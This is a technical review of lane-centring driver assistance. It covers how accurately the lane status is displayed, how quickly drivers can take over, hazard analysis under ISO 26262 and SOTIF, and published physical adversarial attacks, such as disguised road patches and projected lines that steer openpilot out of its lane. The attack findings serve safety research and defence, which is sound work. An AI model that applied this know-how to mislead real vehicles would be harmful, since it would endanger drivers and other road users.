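Measuring the status's accuracy would normally require knowing, for each second, whether the markings were really hard to detect. No such record exists, because visibility varies by degree and depends on the camera. Yang and colleagues therefore used a method from medicine, where doctors may have several imperfect tests for a disease and no certain diagnosis. This method, a latent-class model, assumes that every second belongs to one of two hidden classes, "degraded" or "not degraded". It treats three signals as imperfect tests for the degraded class:

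- The car's status is positive when it is "not detected".
- Openpilot's confidence in the lane line is positive when it is below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- The driver's steering is positive when the torque within the next three seconds is among the highest 5 percent for that vehicle.

Each of the three yes-or-no signals has an unknown sensitivity (Se), the share of degraded seconds in which it is positive, and an unknown specificity (Sp), the share of other seconds in which it is negative. The share of all seconds that are degraded (π) is the seventh unknown. The signals can combine in eight ways, and the shares of those combinations must add up to one, so the recordings provide seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the unknowns.

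The calculation relies on the assumption that, within each class, the signals make their errors independently. Any tendency for them to be positive together must then come from the hidden class. For example, the model predicts how often the status and openpilot are both positive while the driver does not steer hard:

π Se₁ Se₂ (1 − Se₃) + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) Sp₃

The subscripts 1, 2 and 3 stand for the status, openpilot and the driver. The first term covers seconds when the lane is degraded, and the second term covers false alarms in the remaining seconds. An algorithm adjusts the seven values until the predicted shares of all eight combinations fit the recorded shares as closely as possible. It puts π at 0.13, the three sensitivities at 0.47, 0.80 and 0.29, and the three specificities at 0.84, 0.99 and 0.94. With these values the first term is about 0.035 and the second about 0.001,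 so when both the status and openpilot are positive, the lane is very probably degraded.

The status therefore showed "not detected" in 47 percent of degraded seconds. The researchers also counted low-confidence episodes, in which openpilot's confidence stayed below 0.5 for at least two seconds, and silent seconds, in which confidence was low but the status remained "detected". Brackets in the table show 95 percent confidence intervals.

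| Measure | All cars | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded seconds shown as "not detected" | 47% (34–62) | 46% (20–67) | 44% (33–63) | 79% (75–89) |
| Other seconds shown as "detected" | 84% (74–92) | 75% (56–92) | 89% (83–94) | 98% (94–99) |
| Low-confidence episodes that the status never showed | 50% | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Silent seconds per hour of driving | 216 | 271 | 209 | 37 |

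When the status did change during an episode, it usually changed immediately, so missing reports were more common than late ones. The Honda's results suggest that a more complete display is possible, but they come from one model in 80 one-minute clips, and the makes were driven on different roads.

A driver who sees "detected" learns little from it. The lane was not degraded in 92 percent of the seconds with that status, compared with 87 percent of all seconds. "Not detected" is more informative, because the lane was degraded in 30 percent of the seconds with that status, compared with 13 percent of all seconds. The other 70 percent were false alarms, which may lead drivers to ignore the symbol.

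The independence assumption is questionable because both cameras filmed the same road, so a scene that causes errors in one may cause errors in the other. Yang and colleagues refitted the model with correlated errors and obtained sensitivities between 39 and 45 percent, so correlation would make the display look worse. A more serious objection is that the hidden class closely follows openpilot's output. In the seconds when openpilot's confidence was low, the cars showed "not detected" 45 percent of the time, close to the model's 47 percent. If a car's own camera could still detect a line in those seconds, its "detected" was correct, but the researchers counted it as a miss. People could check this by labelling a sample of the video, which they propose as future work.

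### How the car moves when the display is silent

If silent seconds were merely disagreements between two cameras, the car should stay as steady in its lane after them as at other times. To test this, Yang and colleagues examined the car's movement over the three seconds after each silent second. They counted the driver as in control when the average steering torque was above the vehicle's median, and separated those cases from the rest.

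The driver was in control in 78 percent of silent seconds, mostly in sharp turns at low speed. In the other 22 percent, about 48 seconds in each hour of driving, the system was doing most of the steering and the display gave no warning. The researchers compared this second group with seconds in which the driver was also not in control, but the status was "detected" and openpilot's confidence was not low. After adjustment for speed, vehicle model and road curvature, the standard deviation of the car's lateral position was 5.4 cm, or about 60 percent, larger after the silent seconds. The car moved sideways by more than half a metre in 46 percent of the silent cases and 6 percent of the comparison cases. On straight roads the figures were 36 and 3 percent.

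Part of this movement may be measurement error. The lateral position came from openpilot, whose readings are noisier when its confidence is low, and silent seconds are by definition times of low confidence. Noise may not explain all of it, because the difference was about as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the readings should be best. A satellite positioning system accurate to a few centimetres could settle the question. For now, the result is a correlation between silence and wandering, and does not show that a better display would have kept the car steadier.

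The analysis also covers only 500 silent seconds in which the driver was not in control, 55 of them on highways. The clips came from a subset that Wang's team selected because the car deviated or lane keeping disengaged. The rates of silence therefore apply to difficult driving and would probably be lower on an ordinary commute. Light steering torque does not show that a driver is inattentive, since a driver may be watching closely with relaxed hands.

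### Whether the driver can take over in time

Manufacturers rely on the driver to correct these failures, but lane centring can leave a driver less attentive and less ready to steer.

Two studies by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) followed drivers as they became used to such systems. According to Malay Mail (2024), 29 volunteers using Volvo's Pilot Assist were distracted 30 percent of the time. In the other study, 14 people drove more than 19,300 km with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings. They usually responded by nudging the wheel, which a torque sensor detects but which does not show that the driver has looked at the road. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that many learned the timing of the reminders, and that some used this knowledge to continue with other activities.

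Cameras that track the driver's eyes can also miss inattention. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined two fatal crashes involving Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system. In both, the Ford hit a stationary vehicle while staying in its lane, so the crashes are evidence about driver monitoring rather than lane keeping. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the driver in San Antonio looked at the road for only one of the last five seconds before the crash, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less. Each glance reset the timer for the next alert. In the Philadelphia case, investigators found that the system would have counted looking at a phone held above the steering wheel as looking at the road. That driver was also impaired and speeding, so distraction was only one of several possible causes.

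A driver who looks up may still misunderstand what the car is doing. Yang and colleagues note that earlier studies have documented this problem, called mode confusion, in level 2 cars. Switching off one function at a time can make it more likely. Li and colleagues describe a crash in October 2022 in which a car entered a motorway exit ramp at 111 km/h. The steering function switched off without warning 2.4 seconds before the car hit the guardrail, while the rest of the system stayed on for another 0.65 seconds. The driver began to brake and steer 0.75 seconds before impact. In the Chengdu track tests, lane keeping shut off at the same moment as each lane-departure warning.

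Drivers also need some readjustment when they take back the steering. In manual driving, gaze continuously guides the hands, and automatic steering interrupts that link. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an earlier experiment in which drivers avoiding an obstacle after automatic steering moved further sideways, and had less time left before a collision, than drivers who had been steering throughout.

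The table compares the time that a failure may leave with the time that drivers and monitoring systems take.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Lane centring stops as the car enters a 1,000 m bend at 30 m/s (simple model) | 1.4 s until the wheels reach the marking |
| Lane-departure warning on the test track (Li and colleagues) | 0.42–0.79 s before the car left the lane |
| Steering function switches off in the 2022 crash (Li and colleagues) | 0.65 s before the car left the lane |
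| Average reaction to a takeover request (earlier research cited by Li and colleagues) | 2.72 s |
| Average response to an Autopilot attention warning (Malay Mail) | About 3 s |
| Minimum warning for a successful takeover in most on-road studies (cited by Li and colleagues) | 4 s |
| First BlueCruise alert to a driver who looks away continuously (NTSB) | After 5 s |

Li and colleagues propose allowing drivers at least 1.87 seconds to take over the steering. This figure is the sum of two intervals, not a measured reaction time. The first is the 0.47 seconds between one car's warning and its departure from the lane. The second is 1.40 seconds, which is how long before a collision their test drivers intervened, on average, in trials with obstacles. Those drivers were experienced, knew the procedure and were watching the road, so an ordinary driver who has been reading a message would probably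 need longer.

Drivers who wait for a warning in a bend will often respond too late. If they are already watching the road with their hands on the wheel, they can respond to the car's movement before any warning appears. Engineers who rate how easily a driver could control a steering failure should not assume that every driver is doing both. An eye-tracking system that waits five seconds before its first alert cannot ensure that drivers are watching, because a car at 30 m/s travels 150 m in that time.

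Crash statistics show a benefit from lane keeping despite these failures. NHTSA estimated that models with lane-keeping assist were 24 percent less likely than models without it to be in a fatal single-vehicle road departure, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2 to 42 percent. The evidence that lane centring adds to this benefit is weaker. IIHS found 44 percent fewer lane-departure crashes among Nissan Rogues with both lane-departure prevention and ProPILOT Assist, which includes lane centring. But ProPILOT's apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use it, so the researcher concluded that other features of the cars or their drivers were responsible. Jessica Jermakian, who leads vehicle research at the institute, says in Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work* that IIHS data show no benefit from adaptive cruise control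 and lane centring, and that people are more likely to be distracted when using them.

This difference is plausible if the driver is the main safeguard, because lane centring removes the task that kept the driver involved. How the system responds when the driver steers may also matter. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) found that drivers used to a system that switched off when they steered were less willing to steer or hold the wheel in difficult situations than drivers whose cars allowed shared steering.

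## Hazard analysis: from possible failures to safety requirements

Engineers list the ways a new system could endanger people, rate each danger and write requirements to control it before the details of the system are settled. In ISO 26262, this work is part of the concept phase. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) covers that whole phase for a generic lane-centring system. The team worked with NHTSA at a research centre of the US Department of Transportation.

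### From malfunction to safety goal

The rating method in ISO 26262 is hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). It begins with a function, such as steering the car back towards the middle of its lane. The engineers then suppose a malfunction, for example that the system steers too little, and place it in a driving situation, such as a fast road. They rate the resulting danger on three scales:

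- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- Exposure runs from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability). It measures how often cars are in the driving situation, not how often the malfunction occurs.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). It depends on how well the driver and other people nearby can prevent the harm.

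A table in the standard converts the three classes into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Adding the class numbers gives the same answer. A total of 7 is ASIL A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D, the strictest level. A total below 7 is QM, for "quality management", which means ordinary quality control is enough. A potentially fatal hazard can therefore get no ASIL if the situation is very rare and drivers can normally cope with it (S3 + E1 + C2 = 6).

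A higher ASIL requires stricter development and better self-checks. Self-checks with low diagnostic coverage might detect only sensor readings that are stuck or out of range. Those with medium coverage might also detect a constant offset, and those with high coverage might detect oscillations as well.

The table rates one lane-keeping hazard twice. The car is travelling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway when lane centring steers too little, and it hits a solid object beside the road.

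| | Attentive driver | Inattentive driver |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 (over 10% of driving time) | E4 |
| Controllability | C1 (simply controllable) | C3 |
| Total | 8 | 10 |
| Rating | ASIL B | ASIL D |

Becker and colleagues published the ratings for the inattentive driver. They rated the hazard B overall for an attentive driver, which requires C1 when the other ratings are S3 and E4. The overall rating drops from D to B only because the driver is assumed to be attentive.

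The analysis covers both cases because drivers reportedly misuse level 2 systems and because studies of reaction times disagree. In one study, distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a sound or vibration. Other studies suggest that a driver's attention takes around 10 seconds to return to the road. If lane centring stops at the start of the 1,000 m bend in the opening section, the car is 0.22 m off centre after 0.7 seconds, and its wheels reach the marking after 1.4 seconds. A driver who starts to steer after 0.7 seconds therefore has a fair chance of staying in the lane, but a driver who takes 10 seconds has no chance.

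Engineers repeat the rating for every driving situation and assign the hazard its worst result. Becker and colleagues defined each situation by speed (four bands), road type (six types), whether the driver is manoeuvring and whether pedestrians are present. They kept 48 of the 96 possible combinations, dropping unrealistic ones such as very high speed on a local road. They did not include bends, weather or light as variables, although they noted that the shape of the road strongly affects how fast a car leaves its lane.

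Finally, engineers turn each hazard into a safety goal, a top-level requirement with the same ASIL as the hazard. In this example, the goal is to prevent the system from steering so little that the car leaves its lane.

### One steering request, three methods

Engineers must find hazards before HARA can rate them. ISO 26262 does not prescribe a method for finding them, and Becker and colleagues used three. The differences between these methods are easiest to see when applied to the same case, where a car has drifted to the left and the control module must request steering to the right.

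A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the system should do. Analysts take each function and apply guidewords that describe ways the system could depart from it. The table shows the seven guidewords that the team applied to the steering torque calculation.

| Guideword | What the module does | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of function | Calculates no torque | Too little steering |
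| More than intended | Calculates too much torque | Too much steering |
| Less than intended | Calculates too little torque | Too little steering |
| Intermittent | Calculates the torque only some of the time | Either |
| Incorrect direction | Steers further left | Too much steering |
| Not requested | Requests torque when the car is already on its path | Too much steering |
| Locked function | Requests the same torque wherever the car is | Either |

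For all 24 functions of the system, the analysts found 153 malfunctions, 113 of which could lead to a hazard.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with how each part can fail and works up to the effect on the vehicle. For the control module, one failure mode is that the torque calculation fails, which may cause the car to leave its lane. Analysts list the possible causes, including a damaged circuit board, a short circuit, corrupted software parameters and an error in the algorithm. A full FMEA also estimates how likely each cause is and how likely the existing checks are to detect it. Becker and colleagues left out those steps because the estimates require a specific design, and they were analysing a generic system. They still found 53 failure modes and 211 potential faults.

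System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. It starts from a loss, here a crash, and works down through a diagram of who or what controls the car. The control module sends a steering request to the power steering, which turns the wheels and moves the car. The camera and motion sensors measure the result and send their measurements to the module, which updates its estimate of where the car is, known as its process model, and sends the next request. The driver forms a second control loop by watching the road and the dashboard, judging what the system is doing, and steering the car or switching the system on or off. Other systems, such as stability control, may also send requests.

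The analysts then ask how each command could be unsafe. The original method has four kinds of unsafe control action:

- The controller does not give a command that safety requires. The car drifts left and the module requests nothing.
- The controller gives a command that creates a hazard. The module steers further left.
- The controller gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order. The module waits until the wheels are on the marking.
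- The controller stops the command too soon or continues it for too long. The car returns to the centre, but the module keeps steering right.

Becker and colleagues added incorrect strength and incorrect execution, making six kinds. They also examined each command in different circumstances. For the steering request, they considered whether it pointed towards or away from the target path, and whether other systems were requesting movement in the same direction, the opposite direction, both or neither. An algorithm merged the overlapping results into 11 unsafe control actions for this request. The analysis covered six commands, three of them the driver's, and produced 48 unsafe control actions in total.

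In one of the combinations examined with STPA, the module calculates that the car should steer right, towards the lane centre, while an emergency system is steering left around a pedestrian. Sending the module's request would interfere with the emergency manoeuvre, but sending nothing would let the car leave its lane. The analysts marked both as hazardous, so the car needs a rule for which system has priority. Applying the HAZOP guidewords to the torque calculation does not reveal this conflict, because the calculation is correct, and FMEA is also likely to miss it, because no part has failed.

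In the second step of STPA, analysts look for causes of each unsafe control action. In one of the team's examples, the module requests too much steering because it does not account for the turning effect of stability control braking the wheels on one side. The team listed 1,005 causal factors in total.

### The 2018 assessment of lane centring

The generic system in the assessment has lane sensors, a control module, sensors that check the driver's attention, switches and a dashboard display. The module calculates a target path and sends requests to the steering, or possibly to the brakes or a differential that can drive the left and right wheels differently. Becker and colleagues assumed the same basic architecture at automation levels 1 to 5. They also assumed that the steering and brakes worked, since separate studies covered those. The assessment excluded perception failures without an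 electronic fault, such as those caused by poor light.

The analysis produced five hazards at the level of the whole vehicle, each with a matching safety goal.

| Safety goal | Level 1, and level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a disengaged driver, and levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent too little steering that lets the car leave its lane | B | D |
| Prevent too much steering that takes the car out of its lane | D | D |
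| Prevent unexpected loss of lane centring | B | D |
| Ensure a proper handover between driver and system | B | D (at levels 4 and 5, only if a person can take over) |
| Coordinate steering with other vehicle systems | B | D |

Too much steering is rated D even with an engaged driver, probably because the analysts assumed no limit on the system's torque. A strong push is much harder for a driver to override than a weak one. The analysts rated the hazards before adding protections such as a torque limit, then wrote requirements for those protections.

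They derived 47 functional safety requirements by following ISO 26262's concept phase. Another 26 fell outside that phase's scope, and for these they also drew on a US military safety standard.

| Part of the system | Functional safety requirements | Additional requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | 9, e.g. record what happened at each move to a safe state | 4, e.g. check the calibration of critical sensors periodically |
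| Control module | 20, e.g. limit steering authority so that the driver can take over | 14, e.g. detect perception failures due to weather or stray markings |
| Lane sensors | 3, e.g. show that backup sensors of different types work as well together as identical ones | 1: report often enough to meet the safety goals |
| Driver-attention sensors | 2, e.g. limit false positives | 1: report often enough |
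| Driver's controls | 2, e.g. detect faults in the main switch | 3, e.g. avoid confusing the driver about what is on |
| Power supply | 1: support the chosen fail-safe or fail-operational design | None |
| Communications | 2, e.g. inform the system of a data-bus malfunction | 1: detect unauthorised access |
| Connected systems | 8, e.g. confirm that the car issued a warning | 2, e.g. report often enough |

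The assessment does not identify any individual requirement that came from STPA alone. Its abstract attributes all 73 to STPA, while the main text also credits FMEA, ISO 26262 and industry practice. One hazard, in which neither the driver nor the system is steering, did come only from STPA, and the analysts later merged it into the handover hazard.

Many of the requirements leave a number "to be determined", such as the maximum time the module may take to calculate a correction. An engineer could use the simple motion model to choose this limit. In the 1,000 m bend at 30 m/s, allowing 5 cm of drift before the correction begins would set the limit at a third of a second.

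The team also proposed seven example test scenarios. In one, testers may cut the power to the control module while the driver is not paying attention. The system passes if it detects the fault and keeps control until the driver is ready, or moves to a suitable safe state.

This test exposes a problem with the design that Becker and colleagues assumed, in which level 1 and 2 systems switch off when the driver stops paying attention, as products of the time did. In their own STPA, they classed this as an unsafe control action, because nobody might then be steering. One way to avoid this is to stop the car instead, as UN Regulation 171 now requires.

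### Finding dangers that involve no fault

The assessment left out cameras that work as designed but cannot find the lane. These cases belong to the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of ISO 21448. A SOTIF analysis looks for the triggering conditions that turn a performance limit into dangerous behaviour, and sorts driving scenarios into four areas:

| | The system handles it safely | The system does not |
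|---|---|---|
| Designers know of the scenario | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Designers do not know of it | Area 4 | Area 3 |

If engineers know that the camera detects white lines poorly on pale concrete, that scenario is in area 2. They can move it to area 1 by improving the camera or restricting where the system works. Area 3 holds the scenarios that nobody has thought of. Analysis, simulation and road tests may uncover some of these, which moves them to area 2.

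In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied the method to a level 3 "highway chauffeur", which keeps and changes lanes on divided highways. They used a 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 that officially covered only levels 1 and 2. To prompt ideas, they compiled 210 scenario variables, many from the categories the US government uses to record fatal crashes. They found four hazards, 59 triggering events related to system limits and 22 to foreseeable misuse, and suggested 126 countermeasures.

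Ten of the triggering events concern the camera. Dirt may cover the markings, a shadow may look like a line, or the lines may contrast too little with the road. Others arise from how the system compensates for poor markings. For example, it may follow the car in front while that car is swerving. The suggested countermeasure is to compare the leading car's path with fixed landmarks. The camera also cannot see a crosswind, but the system can monitor the difference between its planned path and the car's actual path.

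The risk assessment is simpler than in HARA. Engineers must address any hazardous event that could injure someone and is not easily controllable, but they do not assign it an ASIL. The team used crash data to judge severity but could not base the controllability ratings on it, so they assumed that the driver was not engaged and could not step in quickly enough.

In 2018, "unexpected loss of lane centring" was a hazard in its own right. In the 2020 study, Becker and colleagues left it out of the SOTIF analysis because they regarded it as the result of an electronic failure. That decision is open to question because the OpenLKA recordings contain many disengagements in which the markings were hard to see and nothing appeared to be broken. A separate safety goal, to warn the driver in time before the system disengages, partly addresses such cases.

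The experts the team interviewed agreed that engineers are unlikely to empty area 3. Manufacturers must therefore decide how much unknown risk is acceptable and show that they have stayed below that level. ISO gives an example target of an endurance run of a set length without hazardous behaviour. If such behaviour occurs at random and at a constant rate, the system must run for about 300,000 hours without it to show with 95 percent confidence that it happens less than once per 100,000 hours. The test routes must also resemble the roads and weather that customers will meet. The 2022 standard covers all levels of automation and adds a clause on monitoring the function once customers are using it, so that manufacturers can deal with scenarios that testing missed.

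### Objections and replies

None of these methods can show that its list of hazards is complete. Becker and colleagues state that their list of 153 malfunctions is not exhaustive, and that the result depends on how analysts define the system, interpret the guidewords and use their judgement. To address this, they combined several methods. HAZOP and STPA produced nearly the same hazards, but this is weak evidence of completeness because one team used both and then reconciled the results. Having a second team do the analysis independently would be a better test.

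The boundary that analysts draw around the system also determines what they find. In *Road Infrastructure Requirements for Improved Performance of Lane Assistance Systems*, Reddy (2019) used STPA on behalf of a Dutch road authority. The analysis included the road but not the driver, so it produced requirements for road builders, including large enough curve radii, sufficient transitions between successive bends, and strong contrast between the markings and the road surface. The US assessment contains no such requirements because it treated the road as outside the system.

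The recalls described earlier offer a rough check on the 2018 lists. The assessment's requirements included limits on false fault detection in connected systems, the problem behind the Acura recall, and a limit on steering authority so that drivers could take over, which was difficult in VinFast's cars. The analysts had therefore anticipated these kinds of failure years earlier. However, the requirements contain no figures and are worded broadly enough to fit many failures. The recalls also don't show whether the manufacturers failed to meet similar requirements of their own or never wrote any.

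A long list of causal factors may also lead analysts to focus on the wrong ones. Of the 1,005 causal factors, 601 were outside disturbances or interference from other components, such as vibration, moisture and electrical noise, and only 29 were software errors. The team also reviewed 12 owner complaints about lane-keeping systems, and most of those that gave a cause pointed to software, according to NHTSA's appendices to the *Functional Safety Assessment* (2018). These complaints are weak evidence because there were so few and the owners had no access to the code, but they show why the number of causes in a category doesn't measure its risk.

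Triggering conditions need testing too. The 2020 study lists low light among the conditions that may impair a camera. But when Reddy drove two cars over about 600 km of provincial roads, their systems were more likely to detect both lane lines in the dark than in any other condition except rain, which was mostly light rain. Headlights on reflective paint might explain this. An analyst's list may include plausible triggers that are harmless for a particular camera and omit real ones.

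The ratings also depend on judgement. The HAZOP tables that NHTSA published classify lane centring that "does not deactivate" when the driver switches it off as a hazard, but not lane centring that is "stuck in activated mode". A driver would struggle to tell the two apart. The analysts may have had different situations in mind, but the tables include no explanation for the difference.

Controllability is the least certain of the three scales. ISO 26262 gives no clear guidance on rating it for automated vehicles, so Becker and colleagues chose C3, the most cautious class, for levels 4 and 5. This avoids overestimating controllability, but with a disengaged driver all five safety goals are rated D, so engineers can no longer use the ASIL to decide which hazard matters most.

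For level 2, the team published both sets of ratings and stated the assumption behind each. A manufacturer may use the lower set only if its design ensures that the driver stays engaged. The studies of distracted drivers in the previous section suggest that many cars on the road do not meet this condition. For those cars, the ratings for a disengaged driver are more realistic.

FMEA is harder to apply to neural networks because it needs a list of the ways a part can fail. Engineers know that a wire can break or short-circuit. But a lane-detection network can miss a lane marking even when all the hardware and code work as intended, and nobody can list in advance every image that will cause this. Some of the triggering events in the 2020 study concern the edge-finding and line-fitting steps of older software. Engineers can ask how each of these steps might go wrong, but a trained network may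 have no such separate steps to examine.

ISO addresses the problem by including AI-based algorithms in the scope of SOTIF. Engineers can treat the network as a component with performance limits and test it to find its triggering conditions, without a list of internal failure modes. Little experience of doing this has been published yet. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) reports little experience with SOTIF and few case studies. Its case study is a trajectory planner that uses model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best path from an explicit model of the car's motion. The explicit model makes the planner easier to analyse than a learned camera system.

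Analysts using STPA identify which errors in the controller's information would make it act unsafely, so they do not need a list of failure modes. If a position error of more than 0.3 m could take the car out of its lane, they can require the camera software to estimate position to within 0.3 m, whether or not it uses a neural network. This requirement is precise, but STPA cannot show that the software meets it in every scene the car will encounter.

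## Attacks on what the camera sees

Camera software that estimates the lane well on ordinary roads may still fail in some scenes, and an attacker can create such a scene deliberately. In a physical-world attack on lane detection, somebody changes the appearance of the road so that the software reports lane lines in the wrong place. The attacker never touches the car, which steers smoothly along a lane that does not exist. (Attackers can also send false messages over the car's network or corrupt the software's training data, which the next section covers.)

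### What the attacker needs

Security researchers start from a threat model, which lists what they assume an attacker knows and can do. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows how the lane-detection network works internally, whereas in a black-box attack they can only observe how it responds to images.

Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Dirty Road Can Attack*, assumed a white-box attacker, who knows how the lane-keeping system works. They argued that the attacker could buy or rent the same car model and reverse-engineer its software, as others had done with Tesla's Autopilot. They also assumed that the attacker can drive the target road beforehand to record what the camera sees, and can work on the road surface. The victim is assumed to drive at the speed limit with no vehicle close in front.

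The attack must also move the car before an attentive driver can correct it. Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the car reached the lane marking within 2.5 seconds, which they took as the average reaction time to a road hazard. On a highway lane 3.6 m wide, the car had to move 0.735 m sideways, which implies a vehicle about 2.1 m wide. On narrower local roads, the distance was 0.285 m. The attacker must also avoid alarming the driver, because a driver who is suspicious of the road ahead may take over before the attack begins.

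### Early attacks on Tesla and openpilot

The first demonstrations used false lane lines. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* (Sato and Chen, 2021) describes two such attacks on a Tesla Model S. One team misled the car into the adjacent lane with several small stickers, and another misled it at night with lines projected from a drone. Both attacks were tested on Tesla's own system, but the stickers were on a stretch of road without lane lines, and lane centring is designed for roads that have them.

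Sato and colleagues studied roads with lane lines and disguised their attack as a dirty road-repair patch. They tested it on openpilot, the open-source program from the OpenLKA study, in 80 scenarios from recordings of real drives. They added the patch to the video digitally and used a model of the car's motion to calculate how the view would change as the car responded. The attack succeeded in at least 97.5 percent of the scenarios, and the successful attacks took about 0.9 seconds on average. False lane lines covering the same area succeeded in at most 54 percent.

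Limits on steering would not prevent a lane departure this fast. In the simple motion model, a car that starts in the centre of the lane and stays within the acceleration and jerk limits of UN Regulation 171 can move 0.735 m sideways in about one second.

The assumed reaction time of 2.5 seconds may be too long for a driver who is holding the wheel. In a study cited in the previous section, distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning. By then, the car in this example is 0.29 m off centre and moving outwards at 1.2 m/s, so the driver has about 0.3 seconds to stop the drift. A quick driver might stop it in time, but the attack may come without a warning.

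In a study with 100 participants, fewer than 25 percent chose to take over driving before the patch took effect, even when the patch was most conspicuous. Participants were no more suspicious of less conspicuous versions than of a clean road repair.

In a driving simulator, the attack made the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 different starting positions. The researchers also installed openpilot on a 2019 Toyota Camry and drove it at about 45 km/h along a little-used dead-end road. They fed false lane data from the simulator directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road. The Camry hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all ten trials with the false data and in none of the ten without it.

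The car's other safety functions did not prevent these collisions. The lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same false lane data. Toyota's forward collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and its automatic emergency braking never activated.

A separate test used a real, stationary camera and a printed road and patch at one-twelfth scale. The steering command from openpilot was 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees the researchers had predicted. The command remained strongly to the left under 12 lighting conditions.

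These experiments show that a printed patch can mislead the software through a real camera, and that false lane data can steer a real car into an obstacle, but no single drive demonstrated both. Sato and colleagues never tested a full-size patch on a moving car because they lacked a private test site and openpilot would not engage on the Camry below 45 km/h. They also did not test any carmaker's own lane-centring software.

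### Why a misled camera may not move the car

An error in one camera image barely moves a car running Openpilot, because the software limits how far the steering can turn before the next image arrives. Sato and colleagues calculated that at 72 km/h, even an extreme error would move the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm. An attack must therefore work on many successive images as the car's movement changes the view.

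An attack that succeeds against a single component may not change how the vehicle behaves. *On the System-Level Effectiveness of Physical Object-Hiding Adversarial Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested two well-known attacks that hide stop signs from cameras. Neither affected the behaviour of a complete driving system at the usual speeds for roads with stop signs. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), by the same group, argues that earlier studies of object-hiding attacks measured only the effect on the AI component. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites this work for the finding that an attack can make a detector miss an object more than 70 percent of the time without changing what the vehicle does.

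That finding may not fully apply to lane keeping. A driving system can store a stop sign detected in an earlier image, so it may still stop even if it misses the sign in most images. In lane centring, a consistent error in the lane estimate directly affects the steering.

Steering attacks can also fail after they change the car's planned direction. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on three self-driving programs in a simulator. Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three, while those designed to steer it changed the planned direction in two, TCP and NEAT, but neither car left its lane. One reason was a rule that overrides the planned direction if it differs too much from the direction of the next GPS point on the route. TCP left its lane only when the researchers turned this rule off. NEAT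 stayed in its lane even then, probably because of how its controller turns a planned path into steering.

Many lane-keeping systems have no such check. They do not receive the driver's route, and Sato and colleagues reported in 2020 that production systems of this kind generally did not use detailed maps. Wong and colleagues therefore show how a second source of information can stop an attack, but not that cars on sale are protected.

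Two physical experiments from 2026 show that an attack on what the camera sees can change how a vehicle steers. Nguyen and colleagues projected false lane lines in front of a small robot car travelling at 1 to 2 m/s. Its steering changed markedly, but its processing time and frame rate stayed close to normal, so monitoring only the computer's workload would miss the attack. The robot relied on one camera and had no special defences. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), a physical test vehicle followed the attacker's intended steering sequence in both environments tested. That attack targeted a self-driving model, not a production lane-keeping system.

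Standard accuracy scores can also be misleading about which lane detector is safest. Sato and Chen compared four detectors, first on still images and then in simulated highway driving with openpilot's steering controller. The table shows the detectors that scored highest and lowest on normal images. The ranges cover three types of attack.

| | LaneATT | PolyLaneNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal images | 94% | 72% |
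| Accuracy under attack | 51–87% | 53–68% |
| Attacks that moved the simulated car at least 0.735 m | 88–98% | 43–78% |

The accuracy score counts a detected point on a lane line as correct if it lies within 20 pixels of the true position. If both detected lines are slightly displaced but still parallel to the road, the score may be poor even though the car would continue almost straight. Lines that bend within the 20-pixel margin can score well even if the car would leave its lane by following them. PolyLaneNet's advantage may be smaller on winding roads, because it tends to predict straight lines and the test drives were on highways.

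### Whether braking or the driver can prevent the crash

The Camry test included emergency braking but did not test whether a driver could intervene. In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared emergency braking and driver intervention in simulation, using a newer version of openpilot. They altered the software's predicted path directly, by amounts based on earlier attack studies, rather than showing it adversarial patches. Without any intervention, every attack on the steering took the car out of its lane or into a vehicle beside it.

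The simulated driver began to steer back 2.5 seconds after a lane departure warning, or after the car came within half a metre of the line. The researchers also tested a mitigation that used a neural network trained on normal driving. The network took control when its commands differed from openpilot's for long enough. They assumed that it received correct sensor data even during an attack.

| Protection | Lane accidents prevented |
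|---|---|
| Driver alone | 48.3% |
| Emergency braking with an independent sensor | 40.8% |
| Emergency braking using openpilot's own data | 40.0% |
| Learned mitigation | 40.0% |
| Driver, limits on commands, and emergency braking with an independent sensor | 53.3% |

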